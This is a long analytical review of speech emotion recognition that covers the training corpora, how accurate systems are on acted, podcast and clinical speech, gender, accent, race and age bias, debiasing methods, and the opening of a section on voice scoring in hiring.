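Zhang and colleagues list 35 corpora in 15 languages. Twenty-eight are acted, and seven contain speech taken from podcasts, talk shows, television and online media. Of the 35, 24 are labeled only with the emotion the speaker was supposed to express, nine only with listeners' judgments, and two (IEMOCAP and CREMA-D) with both.

This is consistent with the earlier point that most training data carry listeners' impressions, because that point holds when one counts hours rather than corpora. The acted corpora are mostly tiny, and half of them have ten speakers or fewer. The seven corpora of found speech, all labelled by listeners, make up about 75% of the roughly 714 hours in the list, and MSP-Podcast alone makes up 45%. A model trained on the whole list will therefore learn mainly what listeners hear, while one trained on a typical corpus will learn how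 a few people perform emotions on request.

Kang objects to treating such performances as emotion and calls the results caricatures. In the 2023 paper *On the Praxes and Politics of AI Speech Emotion Recognition* and in the interview with NYU Steinhardt, Kang argues that machine learning needs emotions to have clear boundaries and measurable features, which they do not have. Developers have traditionally dealt with this by hiring actors to perform stereotypes, such as shouting for anger. The performance then stands in for the emotion, and the beliefs of a few actors and corpus builders become the "ground truth" against which everyone else's voice is judged.

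Some researchers in the field make similar points. *Emotion Recognition in Speech using Cross-Modal Transfer in the Wild* (2018) uses "emotion recognition" to mean predicting a proxy. *A New Amharic Speech Emotion Dataset and Classification Benchmark* (2022) says that actors exaggerate and distort emotions, and questions the common assumption that actors are the best choice.

Kang's criticism fits EMO-DB and RAVDESS best. It fits IEMOCAP less well, because a director discouraged caricature and listeners could choose an emotion other than the one the scene called for. MSP-Podcast has no hired actors, but Kang's argument about ground truth still applies to it, because its developers chose the eight emotions and the majority vote turns several people's impressions into one supposedly correct answer.

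### Why actors and short lists persist

Recording actors avoids several problems with collecting genuine emotion. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023) points out that provoking intense, authentic emotions in a laboratory can be unethical as well as impractical. Busso and colleagues add that privacy and copyright often prevent researchers from sharing natural recordings, and that they cannot control the microphones or background noise in them. With actors, researchers also know the intended emotion in advance. But *SEWA DB* (2019), which lists several of these advantages, concludes that acted data are unsuitable for training systems to predict natural displays, because spontaneous expressions are much subtler.

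Short lists are also practical because a classifier needs many examples of each label, and rare emotions have few. In research on text, *SHALA-LLM* (2026) merges the 27 emotions in a collection of Reddit comments into six, partly because the finer labels have too few examples. Researchers also copy each other's lists so that their results are comparable. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* gives this reason for keeping four emotions from IEMOCAP and five from MSP-Podcast.

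A short list of emotion labels is enough for some uses. A company that only wants to find angry callers, for example, doesn't need a label for nostalgia. But the usual four labels leave out nervousness, which is probably one of the most common feelings in a job interview. A system limited to those labels has to classify a nervous applicant as angry, sad, happy or neutral, and the applicant bears the consequences.

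### Alternatives to a single label

Dimensional ratings avoid a forced choice between anger and sadness, and may also narrow the gap between how speakers and listeners rate emotion. When IEMOCAP's actors scored their own scenes for valence, arousal and dominance, Busso and Narayanan found no significant difference between actors and listeners in how far their scores were from the other raters' scores. But raters also disagree when they use scales. On Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that can be read much like kappa, MSP-Podcast's annotators reached only 0.27 for arousal, 0.33 for valence and 0.21 for dominance. Averaging hides this disagreement, because valence scores of 1 and 7 average to 4, the same as two scores of 4.

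Using dimensional scales instead of categories does not necessarily bring back the ambiguous clips. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) predicts only dimensional scores, but its MSP-Podcast data exclude every clip categorized as "other" or on which annotators reached no clear majority.

Label distributions keep those clips. Chou proposed an "all-inclusive rule" that retains every clip and every vote, and found that systems trained this way did better on four English corpora than systems trained under the majority or plurality rule. Developers can do this only if the corpus includes the individual votes, which Zhang and colleagues could get for just five of their 35 corpora. An employer could also misread a score of 0.4 for anger as a 40% chance that the applicant is angry, when it is a prediction that about 40% of listeners would choose "angry".

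Researchers can learn about felt emotion by asking the speakers. *Implicit Design Choices* describes the MuSE corpus, which contains recordings of 28 University of Michigan students during final exams and again afterwards. The students reported their own emotions and stress, and crowdworkers labelled the same recordings, so researchers can compare the two. Busso and Narayanan note that self-reports are limited because people may not be fully aware of what they feel. With only 28 students from one university, MuSE is also a narrow basis for judging other people.

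Training data from the setting where a system will be used would address the mismatch that Wong and colleagues found. Romana and colleagues have labelled conversational speech for this reason, and older projects recorded passengers at an airport's lost-luggage desk and callers to real call centres. For voice assistants, Wong and colleagues suggest experiments in which participants believe they are talking to a machine that a person secretly controls. Participants can consent beforehand to being recorded, which avoids some of the privacy problems of using real customers' conversations.

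None of the 35 corpora that Zhang and colleagues list comes from job interviews. To build an interview corpus that could test claims about what applicants feel, researchers would have to record real applicants and ask them privately how they had felt. Applicants would answer honestly only if they trusted that the employer would never see their answers.

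## How accurate the systems are in controlled tests

Controlled tests compare a system's output with labels taken from a script or a panel of listeners, so even a perfect score would not establish what the speakers felt. On unfamiliar speakers, systems usually do much better than chance, but much worse than the figures above 90% that appear in many papers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar voices

Many of those high figures come from tests in which the same actors appear in the training and test recordings. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. It tested each of seven models from five papers in two ways on three acted corpora: EMO-DB, RAVDESS and SAVEE, which has only four speakers. The first test divided the clips at random, as most of the original papers had done, so the same voices were in both the training and test data. The second, a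 speaker-independent test, kept the test actors out of the training data.

Accuracy was lower on unseen speakers than on shared speakers for all 21 combinations of model and corpus, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, with accuracy on shared speakers first and on unseen speakers second. Guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and about 14% on the other two corpora.

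| Model | Altered copies of clips in the data? | EMO-DB (10 actors) | RAVDESS (24 actors) | SAVEE (4 actors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained wav2vec2 | No | 97% → 90% | 85% → 71% | 84% → 59% |
| Recurrent network | No | 79% → 60% | 74% → 52% | 64% → 33% |
| Vision transformer | No | 62% → 53% | 52% → 39% | 55% → 33% |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 93% → 64% | 92% → 55% | 89% → 30% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 93% → 55% | 85% → 37% | 88% → 25% |

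Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drop in accuracy to speaker memorisation. For example, one actor may normally have a high voice, while another reaches the same pitch only when performing anger. A model trained on both can learn a separate rule for each voice, but neither rule will help with a third actor or a job applicant.

Models tested on acted corpora seem to have learned how particular actors sound when they perform each emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far in concluding that most published performance on these corpora comes from recognizing speakers and not emotions. Each actor performed nearly every emotion, so identifying the speaker is not enough to determine the label.

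Part of the drop has a different cause. For four of the seven models, the original researchers had added altered copies of their clips to get more training data, for instance by adding noise or shifting the pitch. They made these copies before dividing the clips into training and test sets, so a test clip could have a near-duplicate in the training data. The audit reproduced this practice in the shared-speaker test but not in the speaker-independent one. On average, these four models lost 46 points and the three models without copies lost 18. The two groups differ in other ways too, but 18 points is probably closer to the drop caused by unfamiliar voices alone. Even that figure includes the results for SAVEE, where holding back the test speaker left only two or three voices to learn from.

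The most robust model builds on wav2vec2, which was pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled speech. It still got 90% right on EMO-DB with unseen actors, though they spoke the same ten sentences as the actors in the training data. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* reports that accuracy is typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in tests with new sentences. Those tests are closer to job interviews, where applicants choose their own words.

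The original wav2vec2 paper reported 75.7% on RAVDESS for unseen speakers, and 84.3% after adjusting the measurements with statistics from the test speakers' own recordings. Baah-Mensah and Owusu count this adjustment as data leakage. The gain also suggests how much a baseline for an individual voice can help. A company may have such a baseline for an employee whose calls it has recorded for years, but not for an applicant.

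### Podcast speech

Research competitions avoid some of these problems because every team uses the same training data and the organisers keep the test labels secret. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) ran one with 93 teams for Interspeech, a speech research conference, and describe it in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. The speech came from the MSP-Podcast corpus, and none of the speakers in the test set appeared in the training data.

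The test set had 400 clips for each of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, contempt, fear and surprise. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which labelled 43.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.432.

The winning system combined 14 models, 12 of which used a transcript of the speaker's words as well as the audio. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, whose team finished in the top three, measured how much a transcript adds. On the development data, which teams used to check their systems, adding a transcript raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 for a model built on Whisper and from 0.376 to 0.389 for one built on WavLM. These models therefore got most of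 their score from the audio, but the audio also contains the words, and Whisper in particular was trained to transcribe them.

Feng and colleagues also show how the mix of emotions in a set of clips affects an accuracy figure. Their best combination of models labelled 57% of the development clips correctly, but its macro-F1, which weights each emotion equally, was only 0.431. Neutral, happy and angry clips made up more than three quarters of the development clips that had one of the eight labels, and the system did worse on the rarer emotions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 57% without mentioning those weaker results.

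As usual, the organisers left clips without an agreed label out of the test set, which makes the competition easier than real use. Such clips made up about 19% of the training data.

However, 100% accuracy isn't a realistic target. Annotators agree only weakly on the labels in this corpus, so a careful new listener would also miss many of them. Without a human score on the same clips, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to weaknesses in the systems.

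### Speech language models

A speech language model can label emotions when a user instructs it to, without special training. Zhang and colleagues tested two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on 35 corpora. They instructed the models in five ways: to name the emotion directly, or to name it after transcribing the words, describing the sound, doing both, or doing both and explaining their reasoning.

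The choice of instruction could greatly affect a model's score. On TESS, an acted English corpus with two speakers, Qwen2-Audio had a macro-F1 of 0.74 when it first described the sound, but only 0.25 when it also transcribed the words. On CREMA-D, having to transcribe the words first cut its score from 0.66 to 0.20. Actors in these corpora say the same sentences in every emotion, so the words don't indicate the emotion and may distract the model. The transcript helped Qwen2-Audio on six of the seven corpora of found speech, where the words differ from clip to clip and can indicate the emotion.

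Two employers could therefore use the same model on the same recording and get different labels, possibly even if they worded their instructions the same way. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction or the audio generally improved accuracy, but so erratically that it was hard to know which setting to use.

On all 30 corpora for which Zhang and colleagues had a comparison, both models did worse than conventional systems trained on the same corpus, even with the best of the five instructions. On the four-label version of IEMOCAP, for example, Qwen2-Audio scored 0.58 and Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the conventional system. Audio Flamingo 3 had an unfair advantage here because its training data included IEMOCAP.

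Additional training on each corpus narrowed the gap. Qwen2-Audio then matched or beat the conventional system on 15 of the 30 corpora. Its average macro-F1 rose to 0.66 on acted speech but only to 0.40 on found speech. Audio Flamingo 3 still scored below the conventional system on all 30, though Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for both models and say that other settings might have suited Audio Flamingo 3 better.

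Zhang and colleagues also argue that speech language models match the spread of human judgements unusually well. They counted each model's answers to the five instructions as five votes and compared these with the listeners' votes. One of their measures was the total variation distance, which is the share of votes that would have to move to make the two distributions match. If two of five listeners chose anger, two chose sadness and one chose neutral, and all five of the model's votes were for anger, the distance would be 0.6.

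On one of the MSP-Podcast test sets, pooling Qwen2-Audio's answers reduced the average distance from 0.72 to 0.60, which is still far from a close match. Zhang and colleagues give no distances for conventional systems, so their results don't show that speech language models do better.

With one instruction, Qwen2-Audio's output was unreadable 93% of the time on average, and the researchers replaced each unreadable answer with equal votes for every label. This accidentally created a useful comparison for the pooled answers. The answers from this instruction, most of them replacements, had a distance of 0.69, not much worse than the pooled answers, and did far better on another measure that heavily penalises ruling out a label some listeners chose.

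### Stronger commercial models

Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 are weak by the standards of 2026. *EmoS* (2026) tests a broader set of emotional skills, including perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Both models score about 27 out of 100, roughly what guessing would give. Two commercial models, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score 54.1 and 53.6, and people score 84.8. On the two tasks about perceiving emotion, GPT-4o-Audio averages 52, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51 and people 83.

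*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), from the company Besimple AI, is a more direct test of a newer model. It uses 280 English recordings averaging about 30 seconds, with 40 for each of seven emotions. Six models received the audio without a transcript or any information about the situation. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, identified the right emotion 44.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

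Debaupte and colleagues also tested whether the models could correctly classify emotions as positive, neutral or negative. They left out surprise, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. Across the six models, accuracy was 49.2%. Four of the six remaining emotions are negative, so a program that labelled every clip negative would be right about 67% of the time if every clip counted equally.

A model's confidence may not show a deployer which answers are safe to act on. In *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the emotion in each of EMO-DB's 535 clips in its own words. Its answers matched the meaning of the official label for 30% of clips, but its average confidence was 0.82.

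| Emotion acted | Answers that matched | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66% | 0.83 |
| Anger | 29% | 0.86 |
| Boredom | 12% | 0.81 |
| Disgust | 0% | 0.81 |

Letting the model choose its own words makes matches less likely. It described acted disgust as annoyance, contempt or resignation, which may be reasonable descriptions of the sound. But the author listened to the same clips and found boredom easy to hear. The model was about as confident when it was usually wrong as when it was usually right, so a confidence threshold would have filtered out few errors.

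Explanations may not help either. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* gives an example in which six annotators all heard fear, but Gemini 3 answered "happy" and offered an explanation for that answer. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

### Consultations in a spine clinic

Most of these tests use performances or public broadcasts, while sensitive decisions usually involve private conversations. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source systems on real consultations at a hospital in Shenzhen. The test used 65 clips of 5 to 50 seconds, one from each of 31 patients and 34 family members. Up to six trained annotators labelled each clip, and the majority label became the reference. Clinicians reviewed the clips with the least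 agreement.

Two of the systems, SenseVoice and FunASR, gave identical answers and got 40 clips right, or 61.5%. A program that always answered "neutral" would have got 38 right, or 58.5%. The third system, emotion2vec+, got 36 right. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for the best result runs from 49% to 73%, so the study does not establish that any of the systems is more accurate than always answering "neutral".

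| Reference label | Clips | Found by SenseVoice and FunASR | Found by emotion2vec+ | Annotator agreement (median kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38 | 37 | 32 | 0.23 |
| Happy | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.76 |
| Sad | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Afraid | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Surprised | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Angry | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

The systems missed almost everyone a clinic might want to identify. SenseVoice did not find any patient with a label other than "neutral". Its accuracy figure also depends on the formula. Averaging the recall for the six labels gives 25%, but Yeung and colleagues also calculated a "macro-average per-class accuracy" of 87%.

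The second figure is so high because it counts every label that the system correctly leaves off a clip as a right answer. A system that never labels a clip "angry" is right about anger for 62 of the 65 clips, or 95%, even though it misses all three angry speakers. When Yeung and colleagues gave the rare emotions more weight in this formula, the result rose to 92.5%, a number that on its own would make the software look nearly perfect to a hospital.

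Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, because the annotators' median kappa was only 0.23 and they hardly agreed at all about surprise. Yeung and colleagues also point out that pain and worry do not fit neatly into six basic emotions.

The study was a small pilot at one hospital. The clinician wore the microphone, so patients' voices were further away, and background noise was common. The hospital made the recordings for patient-education videos on social media, so people may have hidden their feelings. Other clinics might get better results, but a system's good performance on acted speech is little reason to expect them.

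### Where accuracy is improving

Systems are getting better at agreeing with listeners. The winner of the 2025 podcast competition had a macro-F1 of 0.43, compared with about 0.35 for the best team in the previous competition, according to Feng and colleagues. Open speech language models have improved faster. On *EmoS*, Qwen2-Audio scores 27.2, Qwen2.5-Omni 36.5 and Qwen3-Omni 50.6, which is close to the two commercial models. Most of that gain came from tasks other than perceiving emotion. On one of the two perception tasks, Qwen3-Omni scores 32, only slightly above the 29 expected from guessing.

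Some of the progress comes from training on every annotator's vote, as Chou proposed. Doing this let Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues keep about 20,000 clips that had no consensus label. When they trained four of the models on single labels instead, macro-F1 fell by an average of 8% of its value.

Training on one kind of speech can also help a model recognize emotion in another. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on television dialogue, its macro-F1 rose by 0.17 on CREMA-D, to 0.87, and by 0.14 on MSP-Podcast, to 0.34, which is still low.

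The most useful advance for deployers may be in comparing recordings. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that models do better when they compare a speaker's emotional state with a reference than when they label a single clip. This could help detect when a caller becomes more agitated during a call. It is less useful in a first interview, where the employer may have no earlier recording of the applicant.

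### What a flag is worth

Accuracy on a test set is also a poor guide to how many of a system's warnings will be right in practice. Suppose a call centre screens 10,000 calls for aggression, and 1% of them are aggressive. If the software finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag 80 aggressive calls and 990 others, so only about 7% of its warnings will be right.

| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
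|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Not aggressive | 9,900 | 990 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags are correct, or about 7%. The assumed 80% recall is fairly generous. The winner of the podcast competition averaged 43%, although it had to choose among eight emotions, which is harder than answering a yes-or-no question. Aggression also differs from sounding angry, since someone can make a threat in a calm voice.

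The same software could look excellent in a sales demonstration if half the test calls were aggressive, because 89% of its flags would be right. On a complaints line where 20% of calls were aggressive, 67% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of calls were aggressive, most of its flags would be wrong unless it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.8% of the other calls.

A second system would help as a check if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both systems would flag 64 aggressive calls and 99 others, so 39% of those shared flags would be right. But different systems often fail on the same recordings. In the spine clinic, all three systems were wrong on 24 of the 65 clips.

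A person with time to listen to the whole call can provide a better check. A supervisor who reviewed the 1,070 flagged calls would find 80 of the 100 aggressive ones without listening to all 10,000. That might be worthwhile, for instance to decide which employees to offer support after a bad call. If the software instead ended flagged calls or put warnings on customers' records, 990 of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

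To find out whether either use is justified, the call centre would have to study what happens after a flag, including how often supervisors overrule the software and whether employees are better off. Comparing labels cannot measure these outcomes. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study, which did not link the systems' output to referrals, clinicians' actions or patients' reports about themselves.

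## Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

An average error rate does not show who bears the errors. Call-centre software that wrongly flags 10% of calm callers overall might flag 5% of one group and 15% of another. To check for this, researchers compare groups on recall and on the false-alarm rate, the share of people without the emotion whom the system flags anyway. Most of their work compares women and men. Evidence on accent, age and race is thinner, and there is very little on disability.

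### How unequal errors arise

A system can learn to treat a group's ordinary voice as a sign of emotion. If women speak most of the happy clips in the training data, the system may associate a female-sounding voice with happiness, as Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *CO-VADA*. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, tested the effect of such imbalances by skewing the training data but not the test data. One of their training sets, drawn from MSP-Podcast, had 3,357 angry clips by men and 167 by women, but 2,051 sad clips by women and 102 by men.

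The gap in recall between women and men grew from about 8 percentage points with balanced training data to 21 points with a 40-to-1 skew. (These are root-mean-square averages across emotions, which give large gaps extra weight.) On the acted corpus CREMA-D, the gap grew from 10 to 31 points. Macro-F1 hardly changed on MSP-Podcast and fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 on CREMA-D, so a deployer who checked only overall performance would have missed the problem.

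Annotators may also judge some speakers differently from others, and a system trained on their labels will reproduce those differences. The evidence for this is indirect. In the 2002 meta-analysis, majority groups were poorer at judging minorities. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) reports that Chinese and German listeners applied different thresholds for sadness. In *Reading (between) the lines*, a study of written stories, readers learned whether a character was a native or non-native speaker. The readers' personalities influenced the emotion they perceived, but the character's accent did not. A direct test would play annotators the same voice while varying what they believe about the speaker.

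Speech also differs for reasons other than emotion. Someone speaking a second language may pause to find a word, and someone who stammers may repeat sounds or stop mid-word. People with hearing loss may speak unusually loudly, some autistic people have flat or unusual intonation, and some medications slow speech. Ageing and depression change the voice too. A system that relies on pitch, loudness and speaking rate could misclassify any of these differences as emotion.

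### Women and men

The largest comparison, *Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covered 96 systems, each trained on one of six corpora using one of 16 ways of representing speech. Overall macro-F1 was slightly higher for women, but the gender gaps for single emotions were much larger and depended mostly on the corpus. In systems trained on Mandarin podcasts, F1 was about 29 points higher for women on happiness and about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech. In systems trained on the English MSP-Podcast, both gaps were small, and women's largest advantage was on anger.

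Emotions that were more common in women's training clips than in men's usually had a higher F1 for women. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 for the four acted corpora and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the two podcast corpora, though each was calculated from only 4 to 11 emotions.

Part of this link may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a system finds 80% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy, whoever is speaking. If half of the women's clips and a tenth of the men's are happy, F1 will be 0.84 for women and 0.59 for men, even though the error rates are identical. The skewing experiment in *EMO-Debias* is stronger evidence because it compared recall on a fixed test set.

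Speech language models also have gender gaps. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on television dialogue in English, German and Japanese. When the models received only audio, recall differed between women and men by 3 to 10 points, and false-alarm rates by 1 to 4 points. Adding a transcript narrowed the average gap for three models and widened it for two. Ultravox had the smallest gap on audio alone but was also the least accurate, with 25% of its labels correct.

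Real recordings of women and men differ in wording and performance as well as voice. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) kept the wording constant by having a speech synthesizer read the same 120 sentences in 24 voices and several styles, such as cheerful and angry. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised the style 71.4% of the time in female voices and 65.2% in male voices. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live scored 73.0% and 67.9%. But one synthesizer produced all the voices, and it may have rendered the styles more clearly in the female ones.

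A system that passes a fairness test on one dataset may fail on another. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (Lin, Chou and Lee, 2025) cites *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) as showing that significant gender bias can appear when a seemingly fair system is used on new data. An employer therefore cannot rely on a vendor's fairness test done on other people's voices.

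### Accent and language

In *Exploring the English Accent-independent Features for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), Tabassum, Tabassum and colleagues trained classifiers on some English accents and tested them on others. For women with a Bangla accent, accuracy was 96% when the classifiers were trained on the same accent and 32% when they were trained on Canadian and American accents. For Canadian women, it fell from 99.5% to 17%, about the rate expected from guessing among six emotions.

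These drops cannot be attributed to accent alone, because each accent came from a different corpus, with its own actors, sentences and recording conditions. The Canadian corpus also has only two speakers. Using a selected set of features raised accuracy on unfamiliar accents to between 32% and 64%, but Tabassum and colleagues chose those features by their scores in the same cross-accent tests, which probably exaggerates the gain.

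The evidence that dialect affects how well human listeners recognise emotion is clearer. In *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), German speakers recognised emotion well in standard Chinese but much less well in a dialect with different tones and prosody. Chinese listeners also found the dialect harder.

Accent can also affect an emotion score by causing a system to get the words wrong. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which commercial transcription systems had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In their own tests, gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly when the speech had an American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. Neither result concerns emotion, but a system that combines tone with a transcript could carry such mistakes into its emotion score.

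### Race, age and disability

In *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) tested 16 general speech models for bias before the models were adapted to recognize emotion. They measured whether each model represented one group's speech as more similar to pleasant-sounding clips than another group's. At least 14 of the 16 models represented the speech of white, younger, female, non-disabled and US-accented speakers as more similar to the pleasant clips than that of Black, older, male, disabled and foreign-accented speakers.

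They then built systems on these models to score valence. In 66 of 96 comparisons, the group closer to "pleasant" also tended to get higher valence scores, compared with about 48 expected by chance. The comparisons reuse the same recordings, so they are not independent, and a sixth of them compared human with synthetic speech. The Black and white speakers spoke freely in interviews, so what they said may have differed. But in the comparisons by age, gender and accent, everyone read the same paragraph, so the wording cannot explain the differences.

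*Emo-bias* found little or no correlation between bias in a pretrained model and gender gaps in the finished emotion system. The two studies measured different things, though. A system can give one group lower valence scores than another without having a lower F1 for that group.

Two studies measured gaps in recall by race and age on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech. Lin, Chou and Lee found gaps of 18 points between Caucasian, African American and Asian actors, and 15 points between three age groups. They had deliberately skewed the training data by gender, so an ordinary system might have smaller gaps. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 6.5 points by ethnicity and 5 by age for Qwen2-Audio. Neither study's measure shows which group had lower recall.

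D'Asaro and colleagues also report much larger gaps in overall accuracy, including one of 47 points between women and men on RAVDESS. That gap is hard to reconcile with their average recall gap of 12 points on the same corpus. RAVDESS has nearly equal numbers of clips for most emotions, so the accuracy gap should not be much larger than the recall gap.

Better-known evidence of racial bias in emotion recognition comes from systems that analyze faces. In 2018, Lauren Rhue reported that two commercial systems, given official photographs of basketball players, assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. This result does not establish how voice systems treat Black speakers.

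None of these voice audits reports separate error rates for people who stammer, have hearing loss, are autistic or depressed, or take medication that affects speech. Slaughter and colleagues' disability comparison used people reading short phrases and measured associations with pleasantness, so a vendor could not use it to show that a product works for a deaf applicant. Mohammad adds that a system that recognises only some ways of expressing emotion implies that other ways are not normal.

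### From false alarms to rejections

Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and rejects everyone the software flags as angry. The software flags 80 of the 100 angry applicants in each group. It also wrongly flags 5% of the applicants who aren't angry in group A and 9% in group B. This 4-point difference is about the average gap Pang and colleagues measured between women and men for Qwen2-Audio.

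| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry applicants rejected | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other applicants rejected | 45 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
| Total rejected | 125 | 161 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 50% |

Group B has 29% more rejections and 80% more wrongful rejections, although its members are not angry more often. The software still judges 92% of all applicants correctly.

Comparing rejection rates would not always reveal the problem. If the software found only 44 of the angry applicants in group B, it would reject 44 + 81 = 125 people, as many as in group A. The rejection rates would look fair, but more calm applicants would still be rejected in group B than in group A.

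### What repairs achieve

*EMO-Debias* compared 13 ways to reduce gender gaps after training data was skewed 20 to 1. Downsampling discards clips until women and men have equal numbers for each emotion. Reweighting keeps all the clips but gives the scarcer ones more influence. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the speaker's gender from the system's internal numbers, and the system is trained to make that prediction fail.

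The table gives results on MSP-Podcast. The last column measures how much the system's rate of assigning each label varies with gender, whether or not the label is correct.

| Training | Macro-F1 | Recall gap | False-alarm gap | Label-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data, no repair | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
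| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Balanced data from the start | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Adversarial training nearly equalised how often women and men got each label, but it greatly widened the gaps in errors. Earlier studies had found it effective for systems that give each clip a single label. Lin, Chou and colleagues suggest that when a clip can have several labels, removing information about gender also disrupts the relationships between emotions.

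Reweighting cut the recall gap by more than half on one corpus but also reduced macro-F1. On CREMA-D, it narrowed the gap from 0.28 to 0.17 with no loss of macro-F1. Starting with balanced data did better than either correction method on both corpora, although collecting such data for every combination of gender, age, accent and disability would be much harder than balancing women and men.

Developers often do not know speakers' demographics. Lin, Chou and Lee used software to guess each speaker's gender. Corrections based on these guesses reduced the recall gap by 29% on average, compared with 42% when they used the true labels. Automatically grouping similar voices reduced the gaps by 17% for race and 13% for age. Tsai and colleagues changed the voice in existing clips while keeping the emotion, and report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than six other methods that need no demographic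 labels.

A gap can also shrink because the system gets worse for everyone. When Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio with a strong fixed penalty for gender gaps, the average gap fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but weighted F1 fell from 47.5 to 29.7. A penalty that adjusted during training raised F1 to 51.4 but reduced the gap only to 4.3. Shamsaie and Modarressi report reducing a gap without making results worse for any group. They trained an add-on to separate voice, words and expression, and it cut the gender gap in recall on CREMA-D from 4.4 to 1.8 points.

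Calibration by group adjusts scores so that the same score means the same thing in every group. In the hiring example, a flag is right 64% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. The employer could require a higher score before flagging someone in group B, but would miss more of the angry applicants in that group. Calibration requires labelled recordings from each group and knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and treating groups differently may raise legal problems. *EMO-Debias* did not test calibration. Mathematical results cited by Shamsaie and Modarressi show that calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when the measured state is more common in one group, unless predictions are perfect.

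### Why equal errors do not make a measurement valid

A system can have equal error rates across groups without measuring anything, as would an employer who rejected applicants by coin toss. In Lin, Chou and Lee's tests, a program that guessed at random had a gender gap in recall of 6 points, smaller than that of any trained system.

The audits of recall and false alarms also treat the corpus labels as correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants in each group are angry. Annotators identify the right 100 in group A, but in group B they hear anger in 180 people because they mistake a feature of the accent for irritation. Measured against their labels, a system that copied the annotators perfectly would have 100% recall and no false alarms in either group. But it would flag 80% more people in group B, which would look like a real difference in anger. To detect the mistake, researchers would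 need evidence of what people in each group felt.

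## Voice and emotion scoring in hiring

Employers usually want to know how well an applicant will do the job, not how the applicant felt during the interview, so hiring tools turn speech into scores for qualities such as confidence, enthusiasm or dependability. Such a score helps only if it measures a real quality of the applicant and that quality matters at work.

### From an answer to a score

In a recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions alone. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes the format on one of the world's largest interview platforms, where applicants get five questions, a minute to practise each one and up to two minutes to record each answer. In a live automated interview, an AI agent asks the questions and can follow up on the answers. In a survey by the testing company TestGorilla, 21% of US organisations used generative AI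 for at least the first interview, according to *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025).

A tone-based tool scores how the applicant sounds, while a transcript-based tool scores only the text of the answers. A tone-based tool might give an applicant whose voice shakes a low score for composure. The platform that Avery and colleagues studied asks applicants to describe a time when they were overwhelmed or stressed and scores the transcript, so a shaky voice makes no difference unless it causes transcription errors.

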